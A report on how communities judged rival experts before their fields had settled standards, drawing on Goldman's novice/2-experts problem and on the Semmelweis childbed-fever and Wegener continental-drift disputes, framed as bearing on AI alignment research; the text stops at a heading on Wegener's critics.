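# How young sciences sorted sound experts from unsound ones: historical cases and their bearing on alignment research

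## The problem of judging experts before a field has agreed standards

A young science is a field whose practitioners do not yet agree on methods, standards of evidence or what would count as success. Experts in such a field often give confident and incompatible advice. Sorting is the process by which a community comes to agree which claims, methods and experts in a dispute were sound, and it can take months or most of a century. Historians know how the older disputes ended, but the people who lived through them had to act without that knowledge. People who rely on AI alignment research today must do the same. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The field has no direct feedback on whether its methods achieve that final purpose.

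The difficulty arises when a hospital director, a legislator or a funder has to decide this year between two groups of experts who disagree. Both groups have degrees, posts and publications, and the field has no test that both accept. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave philosophers the standard formulation, the "novice/2-experts problem" of whether a layperson can justifiably trust one putative expert over another while remaining a layperson. He stipulated that limits of time, cost or ability keep the layperson from becoming an expert before the judgement is due. He found the same puzzle in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

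### Why ordinary checks work in a mature field

Most people regularly choose between experts without noticing a problem, because they can see whether a bridge stands, a patient recovers or a repaired car runs. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a domain "obvious" when an average adult can judge its results this way. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen points out that an outsider cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely fall down. That is a reason to trust the discipline as a whole, including the licences and peer review its members use to rank one another. Trust can also extend to a neighbouring field. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

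Nguyen calls a domain "subtle" if it produces no results that outsiders can use to tell who is an expert. If it also has no links to a field with such results, it is a "cognitive island", where only experts can identify other experts. He considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples, but he allows for degrees. High finance before the mortgage crash could be checked in principle, but this was so hard in practice that the field was nearly an island for a while.

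In young sciences, outsiders can often check a result but not what it shows. Anyone can count the deaths in a hospital ward, but the experts disagree about which cause the count points to, or whether deaths are the right thing to count. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives an everyday example of this difficulty. Working brake pads are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

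The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described fields without agreed standards in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his narrower sense, is a piece of exemplary research that a whole field agrees to imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools differ in their procedures, theories and even metaphysical assumptions, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Kuhn gave the example of optics, writing that no period between remote antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century had a single generally accepted view of the nature of light. This stage ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it draws members away from the others, and its solution becomes the standard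 against which the field measures later work. Until then, outsiders have no common standard they can use to judge the quality of work in the field.

A second difficulty is that a young science may not yet have any good judges for outsiders to find. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, came from rival traditions in psychology, one that stressed the errors of professional intuition and one that stressed its successes, and tried to establish where each was right. They concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, and that feeling right is not a reliable sign of being right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise depends on immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can supply only where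 the task is predictable. In a young science, it may be that nobody has yet had the chance to develop good judgement, however long they have practised and however sure they feel.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might have for trusting one expert over another: the arguments each side presents, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the rivals (including formal credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. He did not claim the list was complete. All five are useful in daily life, but they weaken when the people who supply the evidence belong to the field under dispute.

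Arguments come first because they are what the public usually sees. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a layperson cannot check its truth and "exoteric" if they can. An expert's case consists largely of esoteric premises, and laypeople are no better placed to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. They can still judge indirectly. If one side rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the first side probably knows more. Goldman thought this a legitimate but delicate sign, because a coached witness can look well informed. Levy is harsher and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Schools that disagree about what counts as evidence will also disagree about whether a rebuttal has succeeded, so they can dispute even which points have been answered.

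Head-counting looks more promising, and here Goldman's argument is mathematical. Suppose that an expert X believes a hypothesis H. The weight of that fact is a likelihood ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false. When a second expert Y agrees, the layperson should multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is false)

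Suppose expert X accepts 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 40 per cent of false ones. X is then twice as likely to accept a hypothesis if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 2, and a layperson who began at even odds should move to 67 per cent confidence when X accepts it. If Y has the same record, works independently and also accepts the hypothesis, the combined ratio is 4 and the layperson's confidence should rise to 80 per cent. But if Y follows X nine times in ten whether the hypothesis is true or false, Y's ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, and the layperson should stay at 67 per cent. A thousand more followers of the same kind would add nothing. This holds even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, as long as Y is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

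Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that they reached it partly independently, for example by running separate experiments or by looking for flaws in each other's reasons and finding none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could assume such independence until someone disproves it. Goldman answered that people in the same intellectual field very often share some common influence. Levy adds that heavy dependence is normal and proper in science, since researchers take most of their own field on trust, and that telling healthy dependence from excessive dependence takes detailed knowledge of the field. In a field divided into schools, the agreement of fifty experts who trained under one founder may be little better evidence than the founder's opinion alone.

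Credentials have the same weakness indirectly. Goldman assumes that authorities certify a trainee who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who accepts what they take to be the basic facts. On that assumption, a credential records agreement with the certifiers. This is excellent evidence in aeronautics, where the certifiers' methods produce planes that fly. In a contested field, it shows that the holder has learned a school's doctrine. A doctrine can be teachable without being sound. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same main title as Goldman's paper, notes that astrology, phrenology and alchemy were all teachable. Long disputes also have distinguished people on both sides. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaigners against mainstream climate science.

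Information about interests is easier for a layperson to obtain, and it can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show which group was nearer the truth, but it gave readers who knew the sponsor reason for caution. Such a comparison helps because one group has a stake that the other lacks. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by all or most members of a discipline, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funds, because colleagues who corroborate an expert would then have the same fault. Levy observes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of being biased by their grants, much as others accuse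 the sceptics of serving industry. He does not think the two charges are equally good, but he argues that a layperson who is really in doubt cannot weigh them. Training also offers limited protection. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on empirical evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

Goldman put most hope in track records. Laypeople can sometimes check an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time ("esoteric") can become one that laypeople can assess later ("exoteric"). Few people alive in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Laypeople can also see whether a repair or cure has worked. They could see that the first Moon landing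 had succeeded, and the number of possible wrong answers was so large that luck could not explain the right one. Once laypeople have verified a few experts in this way, they also have some reason to trust those experts' students and the colleagues they vouch for.

A young science may have only a short record of this kind, or none. Grundmann adds that many disciplines, including history and much of biology, do not make the required kind of prediction, and that scientists check many other predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople cannot interpret. Levy objects that in persisting disputes the experts contest "the markers of success themselves". In his example, one study attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the 2008 recession, while other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. Specialists still cannot agree on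 what happened, even though mortality is among the easiest outcomes to measure.

Grundmann nonetheless believes that laypeople can treat membership of the scientific community as a minimal sign of expertise, because science at its best selects for talent, rewards criticism and keeps competition open, and can then follow the view on which its members agree. He accepts that this presumption can be overridden, and gives the race theory of Nazi Germany and Lysenkoism (the state-backed rejection of genetics in the Soviet Union) as cases in which it fails. This is sensible advice for a mature field. In a young one the second step doesn't help, because either there is no broad agreement or the agreement exists only within one school and the dispute is about whether that school deserves trust.

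Levy reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. He argues that people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims, so the criteria cannot help someone who began by trusting the wrong side. He also thinks that a track record clear enough for anyone to read tends to end a dispute, so the disputes still open are those where track records did not help. This is a strong argument about what a layperson can justify at the time, but it does not address how well different signals worked. A signal here is any feature of a dispute, visible while it was still open, that might tell an observer which side was sound. Only the record of settled disputes can show whether some signals pointed to the sound side more often or earlier than others.

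### Verdicts, dates and the choice of cases

In this report, a claim or expert is vindicated if the field once rejected or disputed the central claim and later accepted it on evidence. Either is discredited if people once widely trusted the central claim and the field later rejected it on evidence. A split verdict means that the field upheld some parts of a body of expertise and rejected others.

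Each of these verdicts concerns what became of a claim, but histories of science often use such verdicts to answer three questions at once: whether the claim was true, whether it was well supported at the time by evidence that others could examine, and whether its author was a good reasoner. The answers can differ, as three people whom Grundmann discusses show. The astronomer Ptolemy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the heavens, yet Grundmann counts him as an expert in his time. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs, so his results were true before anyone could show why. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS; his earlier achievements were real, but they made the later claim seem more credible than it was.

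Definitions of expertise can hide the difference between being right and supporting a claim well or reasoning carefully. In what Goldman calls the strong sense, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a field's main questions, so a learned person who is largely wrong is not an expert. In the weak sense, an expert only needs to know the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly. The strong sense can be applied to a young science only in hindsight. A decision-maker at the time could at best ask who had supported a claim well and who reasoned carefully, and hope that those people were also right. A history that gives a vindicated scientist full marks for truth, support and reasoning, or a discredited one none, therefore leaves out the information that the decision-maker would have needed.

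Two dates matter for each dispute. The acceptance date is when most specialists had come to hold the view that later stood, and the practice date is when medicine, law or engineering had begun to act on it. Both are approximate, because specialists change their minds at different times, and hospitals and legislatures act at different times. The dates are worth separating because an idea may not help the patients or citizens it concerns until long after specialists accept it. A statute, for example, can stay in force for decades after specialists have abandoned the science behind it.

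The comparison covers seven disputes. Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, a deadly infection of women after birth, and the theory that the continents move were both famously vindicated. Eugenics, represented here by the claim that "feeblemindedness" was a simple inherited trait, was discredited. Psychoanalysis received a split verdict. The case from AI research is the long dispute over neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples through many simple connected units. The disputes over N-rays, a supposed form of radiation, and the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers ended quickly and are included as a contrast with the slow ones.

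These cases were chosen because they are well documented, their outcomes are clear enough to classify, and they include both experts whom their contemporaries wrongly doubted and experts whom their contemporaries wrongly believed. They were also chosen partly for their fame, so they are not a random sample and will over-represent rejected ideas that turned out to be right.

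## Semmelweis and childbed fever, 1847 to the 1880s

The most famous of these rejected ideas concerned childbed fever, which in the 1840s could kill a healthy woman within days of giving birth. Nobody knew what caused it. The Vienna General Hospital ran two maternity clinics, which treated poor women for free if they let trainees examine them. From about 1840, doctors and medical students staffed the first clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the second. In 1846 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in his late twenties, became assistant to Johann Klein, the head of the first clinic.

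The clinics took new patients on different days, so the day a woman arrived largely decided who attended her. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of 20,042 women (9.9 per cent) died in the first clinic, compared with 691 of 17,791 (3.9 per cent) in the second. The women knew about the difference. A 2004 New York Review of Books review of a biography by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland describes them "wringing their hands" as they begged for a place with the midwives.

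The yearly figures below come from the tables Semmelweis published in 1861. Chlorine washing began in the first clinic in mid-May 1847, and he left in March 1849.

| Year | First clinic: death rate | Second clinic: death rate | First clinic: deaths | Second clinic: deaths | First clinic: births | Second clinic: births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 237 | 86 | 3,036 | 2,442 |
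| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% | 518 | 202 | 3,287 | 2,659 |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 274 | 164 | 3,060 | 2,739 |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% | 260 | 68 | 3,157 | 2,956 |
| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 241 | 66 | 3,492 | 3,241 |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% | 459 | 105 | 4,010 | 3,754 |
| 1847 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 176 | 32 | 3,490 | 3,306 |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 45 | 43 | 3,556 | 3,219 |
| 1849 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 103 | 87 | 3,858 | 3,371 |
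| 1850 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 74 | 54 | 3,745 | 3,261 |
| 1854 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 400 | 210 | 4,393 | 3,396 |

Versions of the tables differ slightly. Some give 3,319 births for the second clinic in 1848, which leaves the death rate at 1.3 per cent.

### How he ruled out the rival explanations

Semmelweis could test any proposed cause by asking whether it differed between the clinics. Many doctors blamed bad air, the weather or the heavens, but both clinics had the same weather. Others blamed overcrowding, but the second clinic was more crowded. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) describes how he dealt with several other proposed causes. A priest on his way to the dying walked through the first clinic ringing a bell, which might have frightened the patients. Semmelweis asked him to stop, and the death rate did not change.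 Some accused the medical students of rough handling. The hospital halved their number, and deaths fell at once but were back to their old level three months later. Semmelweis also had women give birth on their sides, as in the second clinic. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* reports that this made no difference.

The hospital had already tried exchanging the two clinics' wards. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who visited Semmelweis in 1847, wrote that the deaths continued in the first clinic's new rooms, which made the building an unlikely cause. None of the usual theories explained why women who gave birth in the street seldom fell ill, or why a slow labour nearly always led to the fever in the first clinic but was harmless in the second.

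In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine and a friend of Semmelweis, died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. His body showed the same changes as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever, which doctors had thought of as a disease of mothers. Semmelweis inferred that matter from corpses had entered the blood of both Kolletschka and the women and killed them. Doctors and students, unlike midwives, went from the morgue to the labour ward.

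This idea explained what the others could not. Women in slow labour were examined more often, while those who gave birth in the street were not examined at all. Deaths rose in winter, when more students attended and practised on corpses just before the afternoon round. The hospital's history also fitted the idea. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, reanalysed Semmelweis's data and found a median yearly death rate of 0.8 per cent from 1784 to 1822. The rate rose after the hospital introduced pathological anatomy, with its routine autopsies, in 1823. Semmelweis chose chlorine because it removed the smell of the morgue from the hands, which soap did not.

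### What the death rates show

Popular accounts often say that washing cut the death rate from 18 per cent to 2 or even 1, but the 18 per cent is the rate for a single month, April 1847, when 57 of 312 women died. From January to March, also without washing, the monthly rate was between 1.9 and 3.6 per cent. In June, the first full month of washing, 6 of 268 died, which is 2.2 per cent. *Reverse gullibility and scientific evidence* (1996), a commentary in a surgical journal, gives the fall as "18% to almost 1%". *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) traces the comparison to an editorial of December 1847 by Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese doctor who supported Semmelweis. Hebra used April and May to represent the period before washing.

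Semmelweis had to explain those good winter months. He said that another doctor, Breit, had replaced him as assistant in October 1846, and that Breit and his students rarely went to the morgue. Semmelweis, who dissected almost every morning, returned on 20 March, and deaths rose sharply in April. He concluded that he had killed many of these women himself. Stang and colleagues compare this to withdrawing a suspect drug and then giving it again. The episode fits his theory well, but nobody had planned it as a test. The washing was an intervention test, in which someone changes one thing on purpose to see whether the predicted result follows.

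Longer periods give a fairer measure. Stang and colleagues put the first clinic's death rate at 11.3 per cent from July 1840 to October 1846, and at 2.0 per cent from June 1847 to February 1849. Part of that fall may have had other causes, because the midwives' clinic also improved, from 3.9 per cent in 1841–46 to 1.3 per cent in 1848, without any change in its rules. Subtracting that improvement leaves about 6 percentage points of the first clinic's fall of nearly 9. The gap between the clinics disappeared in 1848, which is better evidence for washing than the fall in either clinic alone.

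The comparison was fair by the standards of the time. Persson (2009), in *Semmelweis's methodology from the modern stand-point*, argues that admission by day amounted to randomisation, though nobody realised it. Stang and colleagues are more cautious, since healthier women who knew the first clinic's reputation could time their arrival to avoid it. But the first clinic also sent many dying patients to other wards during bad epidemics, so its published rates before 1847 were too low. Hidden transfers could not explain the improvement either, because the clinic would have had to conceal about 360 more deaths in 1848 for that year's true rate to match the rate for 1846.

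### The practical rule and the theory

Semmelweis at first required anyone examining women in labour to disinfect their hands in chlorine solution when they entered the ward, but not between patients. In October 1847 a woman with an infected cancer of the uterus lay in the bed where the rounds began, and eleven of the twelve women examined after her developed the fever. He then ordered staff to disinfect their hands before every examination. After a patient with an infected knee caused another outbreak in November, he decided that such patients needed isolation.

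The theory went much further. According to Kadar and Croft, Semmelweis held that "decaying animal-organic matter" caused every case of childbed fever. He thought attendants usually carried it on their hands from a corpse or a living patient, and that it occasionally travelled through the air. In a few cases, which he called self-infection, it formed inside the mother from remnants of tissue that decomposed before her body expelled them.

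A hospital could adopt the rule based on the ward figures alone, without taking a view on causes. But the figures could not establish the theory, because they did not explain why 45 women in the first clinic still died in 1848. Semmelweis could attribute such deaths to self-infection, but this made the theory hard to test, because whenever a woman died without any known contact with decaying matter, he could suppose that the matter had come from her own body.

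### What his critics argued

Doctors outside Vienna first learned of the results from Semmelweis's friends. Hebra's editorials of December 1847 and April 1848 invited other hospitals to test the method, and a former student, Charles Routh, described it to a London medical society in November 1848. Klein thought the fall in deaths was natural variation. So did Levy, an obstetrician and professor in Copenhagen (not the philosopher discussed earlier), who added that the trace of matter under a doctor's nails was too small to kill anyone.

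At the end of 1847, it was reasonable to object that the fall in deaths might be natural variation. The first clinic had had good months before, including July 1843, when only one woman in 191 died, and bad ones had always followed. By 1849 this objection was much weaker, because the death rate for 1848 was the lowest since 1822. Wieger published the first clinic's yearly figures up to 1848 in April 1849, but the *Gazette médicale de Paris* still answered in an 1850 editorial that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance". Kadar and Croft believe this was the main objection in Europe.

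Other critics accepted that washing helped but rejected a single cause. Allchin, in *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever*, quotes a sympathetic reviewer who reported that nearly every obstetrician still attributed many cases to some other, unknown cause. Doctors saw the fever in women with no evident exposure to decaying matter, and even the midwives' clinic, whose staff did not dissect, had lost 202 women in 1842. The disease also looked so varied at autopsy that one cause seemed unlikely.

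Semmelweis's allies sought better evidence, which might have settled the matter. Josef Skoda, a leading Viennese physician, persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to examine the results, but Klein protested and the ministry intervened before the commission could start work. Semmelweis then experimented on rabbits. In 1849 seven of nine animals showed changes like those in the women with childbed fever, but the experiment stopped early, and a second series gave ambiguous results. Wieger, who was convinced of the theory, failed to produce the disease in his own rabbits.

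The record after Semmelweis left is no clearer. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*, a statistical review, attributes the later rise in deaths to doctors no longer washing their hands. Lynøe and colleagues write that handwashing continued in principle, though half-heartedly. In Semmelweis's own tables, the midwives' clinic had the higher death rate in 1851 and 1852, and both clinics had high rates in 1854, so the doctors' neglect of handwashing can explain only part of the pattern.

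Semmelweis had some support in the profession, including from Hebra, Skoda and the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky in Vienna and Gustav Michaelis in Kiel. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), an American notice, called his evidence "overwhelming testimony" that attendants carried the disease between patients. Allchin writes that doctors in England and much of Germany took up washing. England is a doubtful example, because British doctors already tended to regard the fever as contagious and, according to Lynøe and colleagues, washed for that reason. Lynøe and colleagues agree, however, that many doctors elsewhere in Europe adopted the procedure while rejecting his explanation.

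### Late publication, open letters and death

Semmelweis lectured on his discovery in Vienna in 1850 but did not publish his own account until the late 1850s, first in papers and then in a book in 1861. He disliked writing, and he said in the book's preface that he had trusted time to clear a path for the truth. The book contained more than sixty tables and long attacks on his critics. He followed it with open letters, and in one he told a German professor, "I declare before God and the world that you are a murderer".

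Semmelweis's manner gave opponents an excuse to ignore him, but it cannot explain why Klein and Levy doubted the results in the 1840s, since the letters came more than a decade later. Kadar (2019), in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis*, calls it a myth that Semmelweis's character caused the rejection.

In July 1865 Semmelweis's family had him committed to an asylum in Vienna, where attendants beat him, and he died two weeks later, aged 47. Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis*, considers a blood infection from those injuries a more likely cause than the older explanation, a cut finger like Kolletschka's. Little evidence supports the claim that rejection drove him mad. After he left Vienna for Pest, he cut the death rate at a hospital there, became a professor in 1855, married and, by one curator's account, had many happy years. Nuland suspected Alzheimer's disease.

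### Whether he was a good reasoner

Philosophers have argued about Semmelweis since 1966, when Carl Hempel used his work to show how scientists test a hypothesis by working out what should follow if it is true and dropping it if that does not happen. Peter Lipton later used the same work to show how scientists infer the cause that would best explain a contrast, in this case between two clinics. Both accounts fit what Semmelweis did in 1846 and 1847, although he did not conclusively refute every hypothesis he rejected. The experiment with fewer students, for example, made rough handling a less likely cause but did not rule it out.

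Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, denies that Semmelweis was the excellent reasoner these accounts assume, so she is not puzzled that his views were rejected. Part of her explanation was that he had already announced a sole cause twice before settling on his final version. Kadar and Croft show that this is wrong. He never published the earlier versions, and both Hebra and Wieger mentioned sources other than corpses. Her broader point still holds, because his claim about every case went beyond his evidence. Scholl (2013), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, defends him, arguing that he combined several methods of causal reasoning and that critics overlook his tables and animal experiments. This defence is convincing for the link between hands and deaths, but less so for the sole cause, since the rabbit results were mixed.

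Another group of philosophers is more interested in Semmelweis's opponents. On a Kuhnian reading, doctors rejected his results because they did not fit the accepted framework, in which a disease had many causes, notably bad air. Lynøe and colleagues take this view and call the resistance "eminence-based", meaning that it rested on the standing of senior doctors. They also blame Hebra for publishing too early, with weak figures. But if weak figures put doctors off, the doctors were responding to evidence. Lynøe and colleagues add that the much better results for 1848 remained unpublished until 1861, but Wieger had printed them in 1849, and the Paris editorial dismissed them. Their account is stronger on motive, since accepting the results meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. Their advice to present the procedure and its results without a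 theory also seems sound, since many doctors accepted that part.

Lynøe and colleagues were replying to Zuzana Parusniková, who had argued in 2023 that Karl Popper's philosophy explains the case better and that a Kuhnian reading risks making dogmatism look normal. Popper held that science grows when researchers propose bold ideas and try hard to refute them. His account fits the young Semmelweis, who discarded one explanation after another, but not the Semmelweis who wrote the 1861 book. Ehrentheil (1977), in *Oliver Wendell Holmes és Semmelweis Jgnác egy és negyed századról visszatekintve*, notes that Semmelweis presented his doctrine as "eternal truth", which conflicts with Popper's view of how scientists should treat theories.

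### How germ theory settled the dispute

Opinion had begun to shift before anyone identified the cause. Carl Braun, an opponent of Semmelweis, had succeeded him as assistant and by 1862 ran a clinic at the hospital. That year he encouraged his own assistant to investigate airborne organisms. By 1864 Joseph Späth, another old opponent in Vienna, had changed his mind and remarked that nearly all obstetricians now privately agreed with Semmelweis.

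In 1867 the British surgeon Joseph Lister began publishing results from treating wounds with carbolic acid to kill germs. His 1870 study compared 75 surgical patients before and after the change. The sample was far smaller than that from the Vienna clinics, and there was no second clinic for comparison, but surgeons accepted the method fairly quickly. Lynøe and colleagues suggest this was partly because Lister's spray treated the air, which fit the older theory and did not imply that the surgeon was to blame. Lister could also draw on Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, which did not exist in 1847. Merrell (2006), in *Semmelweis and hygiene*, writes that Lister built on Semmelweis's book, but according to Lerner, Lister denied this.

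Pasteur identified the cause in 1879. Merrell recounts that Pasteur interrupted a lecture on childbed fever in Paris to draw the bacteria, streptococci, on the blackboard as a chain of small circles. He had also grown them from the blood of a woman with the disease. Because bacteria multiply, a trace on a fingernail can be enough to cause the disease, which answered Levy's objection about quantity. The discovery also explained how a corpse, a cancer and an infected knee could all start the same disease. Semmelweis had been wrong to blame decay itself rather than living organisms, but he was right that attendants carried the disease on their hands and that chlorine would prevent this. Doctors a century later already knew that bacteria cause disease, which is one reason they accepted a bacterial cause for stomach ulcers much sooner.

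A reasonable date for the acceptance of Semmelweis's views is about 1880. Späth's remark suggests that many obstetricians agreed earlier, but they did not say so openly, and they still lacked a cause they could demonstrate. Kadar also places the vindication some fifteen years after Semmelweis's death, when germ theory was adopted. It is harder to date the change in practice. Handwashing began at some hospitals in the late 1840s, but it was uneven, and as late as 1864 the Vienna clinics were installing an expensive ventilation system against bad air. The 1880s are the best estimate for routine antisepsis in maternity wards. Merrell describes rapid progress in obstetrics after Pasteur's discovery but gives no hospital death rates that would date the change more closely. By the definitions used here, Semmelweis was vindicated on how the fever spread and how to prevent it, but germ theory replaced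 his theory of decaying matter.

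## Continental drift, 1912 to the late 1960s

Continental drift is the slow movement of the continents across the Earth's surface. The Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism* describes the lecture in Frankfurt on 6 January 1912 in which Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, first proposed it publicly. A few others had suggested similar ideas, but Wegener was the first to build a detailed case. Many geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea until the 1960s. It is now part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates in constant motion.

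Wegener could not test continental drift by experiment, so he had to argue from the traces that past movement had left. Semmelweis, by contrast, could change a rule on a ward and count the deaths a month later.

### Why land bridges could not have sunk

By 1900 geologists knew that continents now separated by an ocean shared many fossil land animals and plants. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple and large pieces collapsed to form ocean floors. In his view, animals had once walked from Africa to South America over land that later sank. Most North American geologists preferred James Dwight Dana's theory that the continents and oceans had always been where they are now.

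Wegener attacked the shrinking Earth with a calculation. In the second edition of his book, Wegener (1920), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, cited estimates that the Alps had squeezed a strip of crust up to 1,200 kilometres wide into about 150. That is 3 per cent of the Earth's circumference, so the radius would have had to shrink by 3 per cent too. The Earth's materials contract by roughly 0.0000125 of their length for each degree of cooling, so the required fall in temperature is:

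0.03 ÷ 0.0000125 = 2,400 degrees

This would explain only the most recent mountains. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive rocks produce heat, so the Earth might not be cooling at all.

Sunken land bridges also conflicted with isostasy, the principle that the crust floats in balance on denser material, as ice floats on water. A continent light enough to float could not sink to the bottom of the sea. Two findings supported isostasy. Surveyors had found that the Himalayas pull a plumb line sideways less than their bulk should, which suggested that light rock extends far below them. Scandinavia, once pressed down by an ice sheet, was still rising by about a metre a century. Wegener also pointed out that most of the Earth's surface lies near one of two levels, a few hundred metres above the sea or about 4,300 metres below it. He inferred that continents and ocean floors consist of different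 rock.

Bailey Willis, an American geologist, accepted isostasy and concluded that the ocean basins were permanent, which he considered beyond debate. Krill (2011) notes in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* that this left the fossils shared by separate continents unexplained. Wegener accepted both isostasy and the fossil evidence, and reasoned that if the continents had once been connected and the land between them could not have sunk, they must have moved apart.

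### Coastlines, mountains, fossils and ice

Wegener had noticed in 1910 that the coasts of Brazil and Africa fit together, but he dismissed the idea until he came across the fossil evidence in 1911. A match between coastlines could be a coincidence, so he looked for features that continued from one continent to the other. By the 1915 edition of his book he had a good example in the Cape Mountains of South Africa, which match a range south of Buenos Aires in structure and history. If the continents had never moved, a 6,700-kilometre chain connecting the two ranges would have had to sink. In the north, a belt of folded rock running through France, Britain and Ireland appeared to continue in Newfoundland and the Appalachians.

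The best evidence for drift came from ancient glaciers. Roughly 300 million years ago, they left scratched bedrock and boulder-filled clay in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, while the forests that became coal grew in Europe and North America. Arthur Coleman, a Canadian expert on glaciers, visited the southern sites and reported that ice in India had carried boulders 750 miles north over low ground, which on a modern map is away from the equator. In 1921 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit plotted the deposits on a map with the continents joined. The deposits formed a single ice cap of reasonable size, all of it south of the 45th parallel, with most of the ice flowing outwards from the centre.

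These observations came from different specialists using different methods, most of whom had no interest in drift. The observations independently supported the same conclusion, although Wegener had chosen which ones to include.

Wegener was less fortunate with dates. To date the continents' separation, he used a tally of twenty specialists' opinions on when each supposed land bridge had disappeared. Krill considers the results reasonably good, except those for the bridge between Europe and North America. The specialists disagreed about that bridge, and many thought it had survived until the recent ice age. Wegener therefore concluded that the far North Atlantic had opened within the last 100,000 years. Geologists now put the separation of Greenland from Norway at about 55 million years ago.

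### The measured drift of Greenland

Wegener thought his theory had an advantage over its rivals because astronomers could test it. He calculated how far places that had once touched should move each year by dividing the distance between them by the time since they separated.

| Places | Distance | Wegener's time since separation | Expected movement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Greenland and Scotland | 1,780 km | 50,000–100,000 years | 18–36 m |
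| Sabine Island (Greenland) and Bear Island | 1,070 km | 50,000–100,000 years | 11–21 m |
| Newfoundland and Ireland | 2,410 km | 1 million years | 2.4 m |
| Buenos Aires and Cape Town | 6,220 km | 20 million years | 0.3 m |
| Eastern Brazil and Cameroon | 4,880 km | 20 million years | 0.24 m |

In 1915 Wegener called measuring the distance between Europe and North America the crucial experiment, and calculated from old telegraph measurements that it was growing by 4 metres a year. Another scientist then showed that Wegener had combined the measurements wrongly. By 1920 Wegener admitted that any change in the distance was too small to establish, but he had found what he considered a brilliant confirmation in Greenland. Expeditions had measured its longitude in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and their results implied that it had moved west by 420 metres in the first interval (9 metres a year) and by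 1,190 metres in the second (32 metres a year).

Wegener gave the errors as about 124 metres for each of the earlier measurements and 256 for the last, and argued that the movement was too large to be a mistake. But those errors were based on how closely the observations within each series agreed. All three expeditions had relied on sightings of the Moon, and a fault that affected a whole series equally would not have shown up. According to *Wegener Theory*, a New Zealand newspaper report, the Norwegian government later sent Hans Jelstrup to measure Sabine Island again using wireless time signals. Modern measurements show that Greenland and Europe are separating by about 2 centimetres a year, so Wegener's higher figure was more than a thousand times too large.

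Wegener's figures for the South Atlantic were much closer. Geologists now think Brazil and Cameroon took 100 million years to move 4,880 kilometres apart, which averages about 5 centimetres a year, compared with his 24. His theory was right, but anyone who judged it by the test he preferred would have had good reason to reject it.

### What the critics said

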